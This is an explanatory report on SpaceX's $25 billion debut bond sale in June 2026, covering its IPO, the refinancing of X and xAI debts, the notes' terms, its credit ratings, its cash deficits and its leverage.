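# SpaceX's June 2026 plan to borrow at least $20 billion

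## The borrowing plan and the bond sale that followed

SpaceX is the American rocket and satellite company that Elon Musk founded in 2002. In June 2026 it sold shares to the public for the first time, in the largest stock market listing on record. Twelve days after setting the share price, it borrowed $25 billion by selling bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. The company had lost nearly $5 billion in 2025 and another $4.28 billion, on revenue of $4.69 billion, in the first three months of 2026.

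SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, divides the business into three segments. Space, the launch business, had revenue of $4.1 billion in 2025. Connectivity, mostly the Starlink satellite internet service, had $11.4 billion, and AI had the remaining $3.2 billion or so. The AI segment includes the social network X (formerly Twitter), a growing data-centre business and xAI, which develops the Grok models. SpaceX acquired xAI only on 2 February 2026, and much of the disagreement among lenders in June was about what the AI segment would cost.

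### The listing

On 11 June SpaceX priced the 555,555,555 shares in its initial public offering (IPO) at $135 each, and trading began on the Nasdaq exchange the next day, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). Accounts of how much the IPO raised differ by more than $10 billion because they use different dates. The shares sold on 11 June came to $75 billion, the figure in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026) and more than double the $29.4 billion that Saudi Aramco raised in 2019. SpaceX had also given the underwriters, the banks that sold the shares, a 30-day option, known as a greenshoe, to buy another 83,333,333 shares at the same price. Most large American listings include one.

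The banks used all of it. The total was 638,888,888 shares when the listing closed on 15 June, and SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) put the gross proceeds at approximately $85.7 billion, which some reports round to $86 billion. Multiplying the shares by $135 gives $86.25 billion. The difference is probably underwriting fees, though "gross" normally means before fees. The larger figure is the relevant one for the bond sale because SpaceX had all of that money before it offered the bonds.

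### From the first reports to the pricing

News of the borrowing plan came out on Thursday 18 June. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that SpaceX's bankers would meet investors as early as the following week to discuss a bond offering of "at least" $20 billion. The size could still change, according to Reuters' *SpaceX bankers prepare for potential US$20 billion bond offering, sources say* (2026). The proceeds would replace a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term bank loan that SpaceX had taken out in March.

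On the same day, the three large credit rating agencies, Moody's, Fitch and S&P Global, published their first ratings of SpaceX. All three rated it investment grade, the safer part of their scales, with a stable outlook, meaning they did not expect to change the rating soon. Mealha (2026) reported in *SpaceX lands investment-grade credit ratings as shares tumble from record high* that the shares closed that Thursday at $185, more than 18% below their peak of $225.60 two days earlier but still well above the listing price.

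Before SpaceX listed, its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, and its president, Gwynne Shotwell, told prospective shareholders that they expected the IPO to be the last time the company sold stock, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for an article that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished. The company would raise further money by borrowing. Selling new shares reduces the fraction of the company that existing owners, including Musk, hold. Borrowing avoids this but commits the company to fixed payments whether or not the business does well.

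SpaceX formally launched the bond sale on Monday 22 June. Its announcement, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Inaugural Bond Issuance* (2026), gave no amount. The banks arranged investor calls for that day, and SpaceX told prospective buyers that it had held about $100.8 billion in cash and similar assets on 19 June, as Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026) reported. SpaceX's shares fell by more than 16% that day, but bond investors still placed orders for roughly $89 billion, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX draws $89 billion in demand for its debut bond sale*.

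On Tuesday 23 June SpaceX priced the bonds, fixing the amount and the interest they would pay. The total was $25 billion, a quarter more than the $20 billion minimum first reported. SpaceX (2026) announced that it expected the sale to settle on 26 June, when buyers would pay for and receive the bonds. Davis Polk, the law firm that advised the banks, described it in *SpaceX $25 billion inaugural senior notes offering* as the largest first sale of investment-grade notes by any company.

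### The terms of the June notes

"Note" is another word for a bond, and the June notes come in five parts that differ in repayment date and interest rate. The last column below shows each amount multiplied by its rate.

| Repayment year | Amount | Coupon (interest rate) | Interest per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | $7.0 billion | 5.350% | $375 million |
| 2033 | $6.0 billion | 5.650% | $339 million |
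| 2036 | $6.0 billion | 5.875% | $353 million |
| 2046 | $2.5 billion | 6.600% | $165 million |
| 2056 | $3.5 billion | 6.650% | $233 million |
| Total | $25.0 billion | 5.855% on average | $1,464 million |

SpaceX owes almost $1.5 billion a year in interest on the notes until 2031, when the first part falls due. It must repay $19 billion of the $25 billion within about ten years. The notes are senior unsecured debt, which means they are not backed by collateral such as rockets, satellites or data centres. Under the terms in SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026), they rank equally with the company's other ordinary debts, including any it takes on later.

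Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley managed the sale. The same five banks had provided the bridge loan, and the proceeds from the bonds would go first to repaying them. This is common after a listing, since a bridge loan is meant to be replaced by longer-term finance.

Small investors could own the June notes only indirectly, through a fund. A company that offers bonds to the public in the United States must register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, according to the SEC's *Bonds* page for investors. SpaceX instead relied on two exemptions. Rule 144A allows the resale of unregistered securities to "qualified institutional buyers", generally institutions such as insurers, pension funds and asset managers with at least $100 million invested in securities. Regulation S covers sales made outside the United States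 to buyers who are not US persons. In practice, the banks buy the whole issue from the company and immediately resell it to investors who qualify. The exemptions are based on the idea that large professional investors can look after themselves without the disclosures that registration requires. When SpaceX listed, by contrast, it offered its shares to the public in the United States, Japan, Australia and several European countries.

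### One $1,000 note

The SEC's *What Are Corporate Bonds?* compares a bond to an IOU. The buyer lends money to the company, which is legally committed to repaying it with interest. An investor who buys $1,000 of the notes due in 2036 earns fixed interest, called the coupon, of 5.875%, or $58.75 a year, which American companies usually pay in two halves. SpaceX must return the $1,000 on a set date, called the maturity. Over ten years the investor collects $587.50 in interest. The investor gains nothing more if SpaceX becomes ten times as valuable, but could lose most of the $1,000 if it defaults. Lenders therefore care less than shareholders do about how large a company might grow, and more about what could stop it from paying.

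The yield is the yearly return a buyer earns at the price they paid. For someone who pays $1,000 and keeps the note to maturity, the yield equals the coupon. If the price of the 2036 note later drops to $950, a new buyer still receives $58.75 a year and also gains $50 at maturity, which raises the yield to about 6.6%. Price and yield always move in opposite directions. The SEC warns investors that when market interest rates rise, the prices of fixed-coupon bonds fall.

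Notes with longer maturities lose more value when yields rise. If yields on the June notes rose by one percentage point just after the sale, $1,000 of the five-year notes would lose about $42 of its market value, and $1,000 of the thirty-year notes would lose about $117. That is one reason SpaceX had to offer 6.65% on the notes due in 2056 and only 5.35% on those due in 2031. Another is that a company is much more likely to run into trouble over thirty years than over five.

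Part of any bond's yield doesn't depend on the borrower, because investors can always lend to the US government instead by buying Treasury bonds, which the market treats as almost free of default risk. The spread is the extra yield that a company's bond pays over a Treasury bond of similar maturity, and traders measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. On the day of the pricing, Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX’s Shortest-Dated Debt Is Biggest Lure in $25 Billion Sale* (2026) gave the spread under discussion for the ten-year notes as 1.4 percentage points, or 140 basis points. If the notes sold at that spread and close to their face value, the matching Treasury yield was a little under 4.5%. On those assumptions, about $44.75 of the $58.75 a year is what the government would have paid, and the other $14 is the extra return for lending to SpaceX. The note's yield can later rise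 because Treasury yields rise or because the spread widens, but only a wider spread suggests that investors have changed their view of SpaceX or of companies like it.

### Where SpaceX stands on the rating scale

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to pay its debts in full and on time. It does not assess whether the borrower's shares are worth their price or whether its debt pays enough interest. Each grade on one agency's letter scale has an equivalent on the others, though Moody's writes its grades differently.

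| S&P and Fitch | Moody's | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | Aaa | Highest grade |
| AA+, AA, AA- | Aa1, Aa2, Aa3 | Investment grade |
| A+, A, A- | A1, A2, A3 | Investment grade |
| BBB+ | Baa1 | Investment grade: SpaceX, from Fitch and Moody's |
| BBB | Baa2 | Investment grade: SpaceX, from S&P |
| BBB- | Baa3 | Lowest investment grade |
| BB+ and below | Ba1 and below | High-yield, or "junk" |

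SpaceX thus sits in the bottom third of the investment-grade range. Moody's Baa1 rating is three notches above junk, as Bloomberg reports, because SpaceX would have to be downgraded to Baa2, then Baa3, then Ba1 to get there. Herald Business' *Moody's assigns Baa1, S&P gives BBB* counts only two. S&P's BBB is two notches above junk. Herald Business also notes that Baa1 puts SpaceX level with Starbucks and the home-improvement chain Lowe's, and two notches above Tesla, Musk's car company. Musk responded on X that Tesla's rating was "ridiculously low".

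The boundary between investment grade and junk matters more than any other step on the rating scale. High-yield, or junk, bonds carry a greater risk of default, so they normally pay more interest, according to the SEC's *What Are High-yield Corporate Bonds?* Many insurers and pension funds also have rules that limit or forbid holding junk debt. A company that drops below the boundary therefore loses some of its lenders as borrowing becomes more expensive.

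### Net loss and free cash flow

SpaceX was loss-making in two senses. It had a net loss, meaning that its expenses under accounting rules exceeded its revenue, and negative free cash flow, meaning that the cash from its operations did not cover its capital spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips, rockets and satellites. The table uses figures from the accounts in the prospectus.

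| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 14.02 | 18.67 | 4.69 |
| Net profit or loss | 0.79 | -4.94 | -4.28 |
| Cash from operations | 5.78 | 6.79 | 1.05 |
| Capital spending | 11.16 | 20.74 | 10.11 |
| Free cash flow | -5.39 | -14.12 | -9.06 |

(The free cash flow for 2025 also deducts $0.17 billion of interest that SpaceX counted as part of the cost of building its assets.)

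Free cash flow and profit differ mainly because of depreciation. If a company pays $10 billion upfront for computing equipment that it expects to last five years, the purchase lowers free cash flow by $10 billion in the first year, but lowers profit by $2 billion in each of the five years.

SpaceX made a net loss of $4.94 billion in 2025, but its operations brought in $6.79 billion of cash. The loss included $6.70 billion of depreciation and amortisation, mostly on assets bought in earlier years, and $1.95 billion of staff pay in shares, neither of which used cash that year. Customers had also paid $1.93 billion more in advance than SpaceX had yet earned. These sums and some smaller items account for the difference. SpaceX also spent $20.74 billion on capital investment, very little of which had yet been charged against profit, and ended the year $14.12 billion short.

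In 2024, SpaceX reported a profit of $791 million but still spent $5.39 billion more than it brought in. Companies pay interest and repay debt in cash, so a lender looks first at the cash deficit and how the company plans to cover it, whether from savings, new shares or more debt. The net loss is a guide to longer-term costs because it includes depreciation on chips, which the company may later have to spend cash to replace if they wear out or go out of date.

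Lenders also look at EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), a rough measure of what a business earns before it pays for its capital. SpaceX reported $6.58 billion of "adjusted" EBITDA for 2025, which also leaves out share-based pay and some one-off charges. Lenders usually judge how heavily a company has borrowed by its leverage, which is its debt divided by its EBITDA.

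SpaceX's reported loss for 2025 covers the combined group, because the company restated its past accounts as if xAI and X had already belonged to it. It did so because Musk controlled all three companies. The AI segment had an operating loss of $6.36 billion that year, while Connectivity had an operating profit of $4.42 billion. The loss for the first quarter of 2026 was eight times that of a year earlier, but this overstates how much worse the business itself was doing. Operations accounted for $1.94 billion of the loss, and net "other" expenses, which exclude operating costs, interest and tax, accounted for another $1.88 billion.

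If SpaceX kept running a cash deficit of about $9 billion a quarter, as it did in the first quarter, the $100.8 billion it held on 19 June would last a little under three years. But the company had told investors in its filing that capital spending would increase "substantially", according to Mahoning Matters' *SpaceX preparing AI bond offering*.

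## What the borrowed money was for

SpaceX used $20 billion of the $25 billion to repay the bridge loan, which had replaced debts that X and xAI took on before SpaceX owned them. About half of the total traces back to Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022.

### The debts of X and xAI

Musk agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion in April 2022, and banks led by Morgan Stanley lent $13 billion towards the price, according to Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt* (2026). In a buyout of this kind, the purchased company owes the debt rather than the buyer, so the borrower listed in SpaceX's prospectus is X Corp., the renamed Twitter. The prospectus lists a $6.7 billion loan, two bridge loans of $3 billion each and a $500 million credit line, totaling $13.2 billion. The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk’s debt costs* (2026) puts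 the total at roughly $12.5 billion, probably because it leaves out the credit line.

Banks that fund a buyout normally sell the loans to investors soon afterwards, but these banks could not sell the debt until early 2025, more than two years later. Meanwhile X was losing advertisers, and its advertising revenue fell by $595 million in 2024 alone. The sale moved the risk of default from the banks to the new investors, but X still owed the money. In February and April 2025 X also borrowed $6.0 billion at a fixed 9.5% to repay its two bridge loans, one of which could have cost it as much as 13%.

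xAI bought X in March 2025, paying in its own shares, in a deal that The Next Web values at $33 billion. Three months later xAI borrowed another $5 billion, partly as loans and partly as bonds. Its fixed-rate debt cost 12.5% a year, more than twice the average rate on the June notes.

SpaceX took on five expensive debts when it acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. In the table, "benchmark" means SOFR, a short-term market rate that lenders use as the base for many dollar loans.

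| Debt | Owed at the end of 2025 | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| X loan from 2022 | $6,504 million | Benchmark plus 6.5 points |
| X loan from 2025 | $5,966 million | 9.5% |
| xAI fixed-rate loan | $995 million | 12.5% |
| xAI floating-rate loan | $995 million | Benchmark plus 7.25 points |
| xAI bonds | $3,000 million | 12.5% |
| Total | $17,460 million | |

The acquisition also put SpaceX in technical default on its own $1.5 billion credit line, meaning that it had breached the loan's conditions but not missed a payment. X and xAI had brought more debt into SpaceX's subsidiaries than the agreement allowed. SpaceX had borrowed nothing on the line, and the banks waived the breach on 2 March, the same day SpaceX refinanced the old debts.

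### The bridge loan

Axios explains that companies planning to list often take a bridge loan so that they can delay the listing if the stock market weakens. More immediately, SpaceX used its $20 billion loan to repay five debts, all by 5 March. Reuters' *SpaceX refinanced debt with stopgap $20 billion loan before IPO filing* (2026) revealed the loan in April, based on excerpts of SpaceX's regulatory filings.

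The bridge loan's interest rate was 4.58% at the end of March, less than half the average rate on the old debts. X's lenders had a claim on nearly all of X's assets, but X and xAI belonged to a segment that was losing billions. Although the bridge loan had no collateral, SpaceX itself owed the money, so the banks could be repaid from Starlink's profits. The agreement barred SpaceX from moving Starlink out of the group and capped the company's debt, minus 85% of its unrestricted cash, at 3.75 times EBITDA. The loan also had a term of only 18 months.

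Repaying the old debts early cost SpaceX $1.16 billion in penalties, including $518 million on xAI's $3 billion of bonds. SpaceX recorded a $1.53 billion loss on the repayment, and the rest was probably arrangement fees that it had not yet counted as expenses. This one-off charge was more than a third of the company's $4.28 billion net loss in the first quarter. The lower rate saved about $1 billion a year on the $17.5 billion, so SpaceX would have needed about 14 months to recover the penalties.

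Most reports, including The Business Times' *SpaceX bankers prepare for bond sale of at least US$20 billion* (2026), gave September 2027 as the bridge loan's due date. SpaceX could have extended it to March 2028 for a fee. The IPO brought the deadline much closer, because the loan agreement required SpaceX to put the proceeds of a listing towards the loan within six months of receiving them. The listing closed on 15 June, so SpaceX had until about mid-December 2026. The agreement also required it to repay the loan from the proceeds of "certain debt financings", which probably included a large bond sale. SpaceX could therefore choose whether to repay the loan with its IPO cash or with new debt.

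The bridge loan accounted for $20 billion of SpaceX's $29.1 billion of long-term debt on 31 March. Some accounts make the loan much larger. Rallies' *SpaceX Launches $20 Billion Bond Offering to Repay Bridge Loan* (2026), for example, refers to a "$29.1 billion bridge loan facility". Almost all of the other $9.1 billion came from two deals, in each of which an xAI subsidiary sold AI equipment to an investor and leased it back. Accounting rules treat such a sale as a loan if the lease leaves the seller with most of the benefits and risks of ownership. The first deal added $4.5 billion of debt. The buyer was Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose chief executive, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board, as Pau and Weinberg (2026) reported for The Information.

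This equipment debt is the part of SpaceX's borrowing most clearly linked to AI, and the company did not list it among the debts the June notes would repay. If nothing else changed, replacing the $20 billion bridge loan with $25 billion of notes raised total long-term debt from $29.1 billion to about $34 billion.

### What SpaceX paid in interest

The three rounds of borrowing differ in size, so the last column shows what each would cost a year on $20 billion.

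| Debt | Amount | Average rate | Interest per year | Interest on $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and xAI debts | $17.5 billion | 10.3% | $1.80 billion | $2.06 billion |
| Bridge loan | $20.0 billion | 4.58% | $0.92 billion | $0.92 billion |
| June notes | $25.0 billion | 5.86% | $1.46 billion | $1.17 billion |

Outlook Business, relaying Bloomberg, reports that SpaceX would pay $1.5 billion a year in interest on the $25 billion of June notes, while Musk's companies had paid $1.8 billion a year on $17.5 billion of earlier debt. The comparison is correct, but the bridge loan had already produced the saving in March. Compared with the bridge loan, the June notes raised yearly interest by about $550 million. Roughly $290 million of the increase came from borrowing an extra $5 billion, and about $255 million came from the higher rate.

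The notes carried a higher rate than the bridge loan, but they fixed SpaceX's interest costs for 5 to 30 years. The bridge loan's rate moved with the market, and SpaceX estimated that a one-percentage-point rise would cost it another $200 million a year. A rise of about 1.3 points would have made the bridge loan as expensive as the notes.

SpaceX could not have kept paying 4.58% for years, because it had to repay the bridge loan by December. Its realistic alternative to new borrowing was to repay the loan with the IPO cash, which was earning interest. In the first quarter SpaceX received $213 million of interest on roughly $24 billion of cash and securities, or about 3.5% a year. If it borrowed $25 billion at 5.86% and earned 3.5% on the cash it kept as a result, it would lose nearly $600 million a year until it spent the money.

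### Refinancing or fundraising for AI

News reports disagreed about the purpose of the bond sale. The Next Web described it as a refinancing that turned a temporary bridge loan into long-term debt. In *SpaceX kicks off its debut investment-grade bond sale*, on the same site, Dina (2026) wrote that SpaceX was tapping the bond market "to fund AI". Quartz (2026) described the proceeds as "earmarked" for both the bridge loan and data centres and related infrastructure.

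SpaceX said on 22 and 23 June that it would use the borrowed money to repay the bridge loan in full and pay the fees, with anything left going to "general corporate purposes", which covers almost any spending. It had been more specific about the money from its IPO. In the prospectus, it said that money would fund growth and listed "the expansion of our AI compute infrastructure" first, ahead of rockets and satellites.

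The prospectus also gives enough detail to follow the $25 billion back through the bridge loan to its earlier uses.

| Where the money went | Amount |
|---|---|
| X's debts from the purchase of Twitter | $12.47 billion |
| xAI's borrowing of June 2025 | $4.99 billion |
| Penalties for repaying those debts early | $1.16 billion |
| Rest of the bridge loan (accrued interest and general purposes) | $1.38 billion |
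| New money from the June notes, before fees | $5.00 billion |
| Total | $25.00 billion |

The largest amount dates from the 2022 purchase of the social network now called X and has nothing to do with AI; xAI did not exist until 2023. SpaceX reports X as part of its AI segment, so all $17.5 billion of the old borrowing could be called "AI debt", but that is a poor description of what the money bought. xAI's own borrowing and the new money total about $10 billion. Even if all of it went into AI, that would be 40% of the notes. The new $5 billion would have covered less than two months of AI capital spending at the first-quarter pace.

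The better argument for saying the money was for AI is that money is interchangeable. Without the notes, SpaceX would have had to take $20 billion out of its IPO cash to repay the bridge loan. Selling them let it keep that cash and add almost $5 billion, leaving it with nearly $25 billion more to spend when AI accounted for about three quarters of its capital spending.

On this reasoning, most of the extra money would probably end up in AI, but SpaceX was not obliged to spend it there. The prospectus gave management "significant flexibility" over the IPO proceeds, and the company had other large bills to pay. It had agreed to buy radio spectrum for Starlink from the telecoms company EchoStar for up to $8.5 billion in cash and debt repayments, plus shares. The borrowed money itself went to refinancing, so it helped to pay for AI only indirectly, by sparing the IPO cash.

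### Why borrow with $100.8 billion in cash?

Most of the $100.8 billion that SpaceX held on 19 June came from its IPO, which raised $85.7 billion. At the end of March, the company had $15.9 billion in cash and $7.8 billion in short-term securities. Together with the IPO proceeds, that makes about $109 billion. If the June figure counts both cash and securities, SpaceX used about $8.6 billion in eleven weeks, a slightly faster rate than in the first quarter.

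SpaceX had raised its cash to cover the large deficits it expected to run. Michael Leshock, an analyst at KeyBanc Capital Markets, estimated that its free cash flow would be minus $28 billion in 2026. Repaying the bridge loan from its cash would have left SpaceX with about $81 billion. Since it did not expect to sell more shares, it would have had to replace any cash it used with later borrowing or earnings. Axios, however, found it "hard to imagine that SpaceX needs more money", since the company had more cash than Microsoft held at the end of its last fiscal year.

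Borrowing later might have been harder. Lenders tend to offer better terms to a company that does not urgently need their money, and in June SpaceX had five times as much cash as it owed on the bridge loan. After two or three years of heavy spending, it might have had much less cash.

Before the sale, Matt Woodruff, an analyst at the credit research firm CreditSights, told Bloomberg that SpaceX would probably want to "establish a track record in debt markets soon" because it would need money for capital spending later, in remarks quoted by Mahoning Matters. A first bond sale gives large investors a reason to study the company and decide how much they are willing to lend it. Once the bonds trade, their prices also show what the market charges SpaceX to borrow for five, seven, ten, twenty or thirty years, which makes the next sale easier to price. Robert Schiffman of Bloomberg Intelligence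 also expected the company to need more debt for its expansion, according to Outlook Business.

Woodruff was right that SpaceX would soon borrow more. Within four months, in October, Musk said that SpaceX had raised $40 billion of debt to buy AI chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceX has raised $40bn in debt*). A record in the debt markets did not guarantee low borrowing costs, however. Days before Musk's statement, *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) reported that the cost of the new deal was rising.

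## The case for lending to SpaceX

Moody's, Fitch and S&P rated SpaceX investment grade on 18 June 2026, and investors ordered $89 billion of its bonds the following week, although they all knew it was losing money. They thought the launch and Starlink businesses were strong enough to support the debt. SpaceX also held far more cash than it owed, and it could stop much of the spending behind its deficit if money became scarce.

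### How a loss-making company can be investment grade

A rating agency uses last year's profit only as evidence of whether a company can pay its debts in future. It judges how well the company's businesses would withstand competition or a recession, forecasts earnings and debt over several years, and checks whether the company has enough cash to get through a bad period. A profitable company can do badly on these tests if its customers are leaving and a large debt falls due next year. A company can also do well on all of them while losing money, if the losses come from building quickly.

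SpaceX's ratings were still unusual. Advisor Perspectives points out that Moody's also gave the chipmaker Nvidia a Baa1 when it first rated the company almost a decade ago, but Nvidia had by then been public for 16 years, had little debt and generated more than $1 billion of free cash flow. Tesla spent years rated as junk. Zachary Griffiths of the research firm CreditSights could think of no precedent for SpaceX. "Negative earnings are not typically associated with an investment-grade company," he told Bloomberg, in an article that Treasury & Risk (2026) republished a week before the ratings came out.

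Griffiths' colleague Davis Hebert thought two contracts to rent out computing power would probably be enough to earn SpaceX high-grade ratings. Google had agreed to pay $30 billion in a deal running to mid-2029. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to *SpaceX's IPO* by ABI Research. At that rate, Anthropic alone would pay $15 billion a year, about 80% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. Lenders value such contracts because they make future income easier to predict, as long as SpaceX delivers the computing power and the customers keep paying.

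### Moody's and the Starlink business

*SpaceX, Adding It Up*, a Cape Fear Advisors newsletter article that summarises the agencies' reasoning, says Moody's rated SpaceX under its method for telecommunications companies because Starlink brings in most of the revenue and earnings. Moody's analysts discussed the rating alongside competition in the telecoms industry in a webinar, *SpaceX* (2026). Telecoms companies typically spend heavily on a network and then collect monthly fees from it for years, and lenders are used to that pattern. CreditSights' *SpaceX IPO and Ratings in Focus* notes that the assessment of SpaceX "depends heavily" on how each rating method treats the company's revenue and need for capital.

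Moody's described Starlink as SpaceX's main source of cash and expected it to make the company less dependent on launch revenue, which varies more from year to year, Mealha reported. The 2025 accounts support this view. The Connectivity segment produced 61% of SpaceX's revenue and made an operating profit of $4.42 billion, or about 39 cents on each dollar of sales. That profit is three times the yearly interest on the June notes.

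Starlink had 12 million subscribers in early June, and most of them pay every month. Average monthly revenue per user fell from about $99 in 2023 to $66 in early 2026 as Starlink expanded into poorer countries and cut prices elsewhere, according to Via Satellite's *Assessing SpaceX Finances, Addressable Market, and the AI Pitch Ahead of IPO* (2026). At $66 a month, 12 million subscribers would bring in about $9.5 billion a year. New customers have so far more than made up for the lower prices. Connectivity revenue in the second quarter of 2026 rose 65.8% from a year earlier to $4.3 billion, 9% more than analysts had expected, according to S&P Global's research business (2026), which is separate from its rating agency.

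Not all of Starlink's operating profit is available to lenders, because the business has to keep replacing and adding satellites. Its capital spending was $4.2 billion in 2025, close to its operating profit. Analysts whose forecasts S&P Global (2026) collected in July expected capital spending to reach $20.8 billion in 2028. They also expected operating profit to rise to 43.1% of Connectivity revenue in 2027. How much cash Starlink has left to support the rest of SpaceX will therefore depend on how quickly its revenue grows compared with the cost of its next satellites.

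Moody's also gave weight to SpaceX's importance to the US government. Now Finance's *SpaceX獲標普穆迪惠譽投資級評級* reports that SpaceX is the main launch provider for NASA and the Department of Defense. The government therefore has a strong reason to keep SpaceX operating. This does not guarantee the bonds, because a company can keep launching rockets while its lenders take losses in a bankruptcy.

The telecoms method suited SpaceX's past revenue better than its spending. In the first quarter of 2026, about three quarters of its capital spending went to AI. In the third quarter, the AI segment, by then renamed Super Intelligence, had revenue of $7.6 billion, up from $0.8 billion a year earlier (Moadel, 2026, *SpaceX Falls 3% Despite Fitch Holding Rating After $40B GPU Lease*). One reason for treating SpaceX as a telecoms business had been that Starlink provided most of its revenue. That was almost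 certainly no longer true, since connectivity revenue would have had to grow by more than three quarters in three months just to match AI revenue.

### Fitch on launches, cash and elective spending

Fitch based its BBB+ rating of SpaceX on the company's lead in commercial launches. Asianet Newsable (2026) reported that Fitch gave the June notes the same rating and that SpaceX has carried more than 80% of the total mass launched to orbit worldwide since 2023. That share includes SpaceX's own Starlink satellites, so it is a better measure of launch capacity than of sales to other customers.

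The launch business matters to a lender mainly because competitors would find it hard to copy. SpaceX recovers and reuses its rockets, which lowers the cost of each flight, and its frequent launches, 611 in total, give it experience that rivals lack. PitchBook's *SpaceX Initiation Report* (2026) estimates that Blue Origin, the rocket company founded by Jeff Bezos, spent more than $10 billion over a decade to reach orbit. Fitch considered the barriers to entering this market almost insurmountable over the period its rating covers. Cheap launches also protect Starlink, because a rival satellite network has to pay someone else to carry its satellites or develop its own rocket.

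Fitch also pointed to SpaceX's liquidity of more than $90 billion, meaning cash and other money it could use at short notice. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI*, which is sceptical of the ratings, concedes that SpaceX had $94 billion of cash to cover $66 billion of liabilities. Liabilities include unpaid bills and customers' advance payments as well as debt, so on those figures SpaceX could have met every obligation on its balance sheet and had $28 billion left.

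SpaceX planned to keep at least $25 billion in cash and had no plans for dividends or share buybacks, according to Asianet Newsable. That minimum would cover the interest on the June notes for 17 years, or repay them in full. The rest, about $76 billion in June, was available to spend and would have lasted a little over two years at the first-quarter rate. SpaceX had raised the cash to spend it, so the balance would protect lenders less as it fell.

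All three agencies nevertheless described the cash deficit as "elective" investment in growth rather than a sign that the existing businesses could not cover their own costs. Fitch expected SpaceX to postpone discretionary spending if it had trouble raising money, as Cape Fear Advisors reports. A company with an elective deficit can stop building and live on the businesses it already has, which a company that loses money on every sale cannot do.

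SpaceX's first-quarter accounts confirm the agencies' view that most of its cash deficit came from the AI expansion. The deficit was $9.06 billion, and roughly $7.6 billion of the company's capital spending was on AI. Without that spending, SpaceX would still have run a deficit of about $1.5 billion for the quarter, but its June cash could have covered deficits of that size for more than 16 years.

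Cutting the spending would become harder as SpaceX signed more contracts. Google and Anthropic pay for computing capacity that SpaceX has to provide, and a company that has ordered chips usually has to pay to cancel the order. In the second quarter SpaceX spent $15.8 billion on AI, 47.5% more than analysts expected, according to S&P Global. In October it made a binding commitment to lease Nvidia chips and related equipment worth about $40 billion. Fitch kept its rating at BBB+ because its forecast already included that computing capacity, Moadel reported. By the end of October, SpaceX had committed itself to a large part of the spending that had been optional in June.

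Musk's control of SpaceX lowered its Fitch rating by two notches, to BBB+, according to AllMind AI's *SpaceX receives BBB+ rating from Fitch for notes offering*, an automated news summary. If that is correct, Fitch would probably have rated SpaceX A on its business and finances alone.

### S&P's forecast of low leverage

S&P gave SpaceX the lowest of the three ratings, BBB. It considered the launch and connectivity businesses a solid foundation and the company's financial policy moderately conservative, but it was concerned about SpaceX's large capital needs and its weaker competitive position in AI. Fitch, by contrast, saw renting out AI computing power as a source of high-margin growth. The agencies largely agreed about rockets and satellites, so their different views of AI may explain much of the one-notch gap.

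Rating agencies decide ratings in a committee of analysts. Naveen Sarma, S&P's primary analyst for SpaceX, said on a webinar that the SpaceX committee was "one of the more interesting committees" in his 20 years there. Advisor Perspectives describes the debate as unusually complicated because S&P had to balance SpaceX's strong market position against its heavy spending and reliance on future growth.

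S&P expected SpaceX's leverage, by S&P's adjusted measure, to stay below 2.0 times until 2029. It forecast a peak of 1.2 times in 2028, followed by yearly improvement as Starlink grew and the AI business began to earn money, according to Eastmoney's *标普授予SpaceX“BBB”信用评级* (2026). These figures are low for a company rated BBB. Basenor's *SpaceX Earns Investment-Grade Credit Ratings from S&P and Moody's* (2026) describes 2.0 times as a commitment in SpaceX's prospectus. That is probably a mistake, since management's own target was 2 to 3 times, which Fitch expected the company to meet or beat.

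### Working out SpaceX's leverage

By the simplest calculation, SpaceX was already well above those limits. It had $29.1 billion of long-term debt at the end of March and $6.58 billion of adjusted EBITDA in 2025, so its leverage was 4.4 times. The June notes raised the debt to about $34 billion and the ratio to 5.2 times.

SpaceX held $100.8 billion in cash on 19 June, so it could have repaid all $29.1 billion of its debt and had about $72 billion left. The June notes barely changed this surplus because they added about $5 billion to both debt and cash. S&P put SpaceX's adjusted debt at close to zero. S&P counts leases as debt and probably does not let spare cash take the total below zero.

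A cash deficit reduces this protection whether SpaceX covers it from savings or with new loans. The table shows leverage, net of cash, after deficits of different sizes, starting from the June position. The 2025 column uses SpaceX's reported EBITDA. The other two use forecasts of $19.5 billion for 2026 and $47.3 billion for 2027, which Louie DiPalma, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair, made in the bank's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp Research Initiation*.

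| Total cash deficit after June 2026 | Debt minus cash | Leverage on 2025 EBITDA | On 2026 forecast | On 2027 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | -$72 billion | Below zero | Below zero | Below zero |
| $72 billion | $0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $100 billion | $28 billion | 4.3 times | 1.5 times | 0.6 times |
| $150 billion | $78 billion | 11.9 times | 4.0 times | 1.7 times |
| $200 billion | $128 billion | 19.5 times | 6.6 times | 2.7 times |

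In June, SpaceX's earnings hardly affected its net leverage, because it had more cash than debt. After $150 billion of deficits, its earnings would determine whether that ratio was one most lenders would accept or one that would normally mean a junk rating. Fitch put SpaceX's debt at $38 billion at the end of September and its cash and short-term securities at $89.9 billion, according to Moadel. Its surplus of cash and securities over debt had shrunk fairly quickly, from $72 billion to $52 billion in a little over three months.

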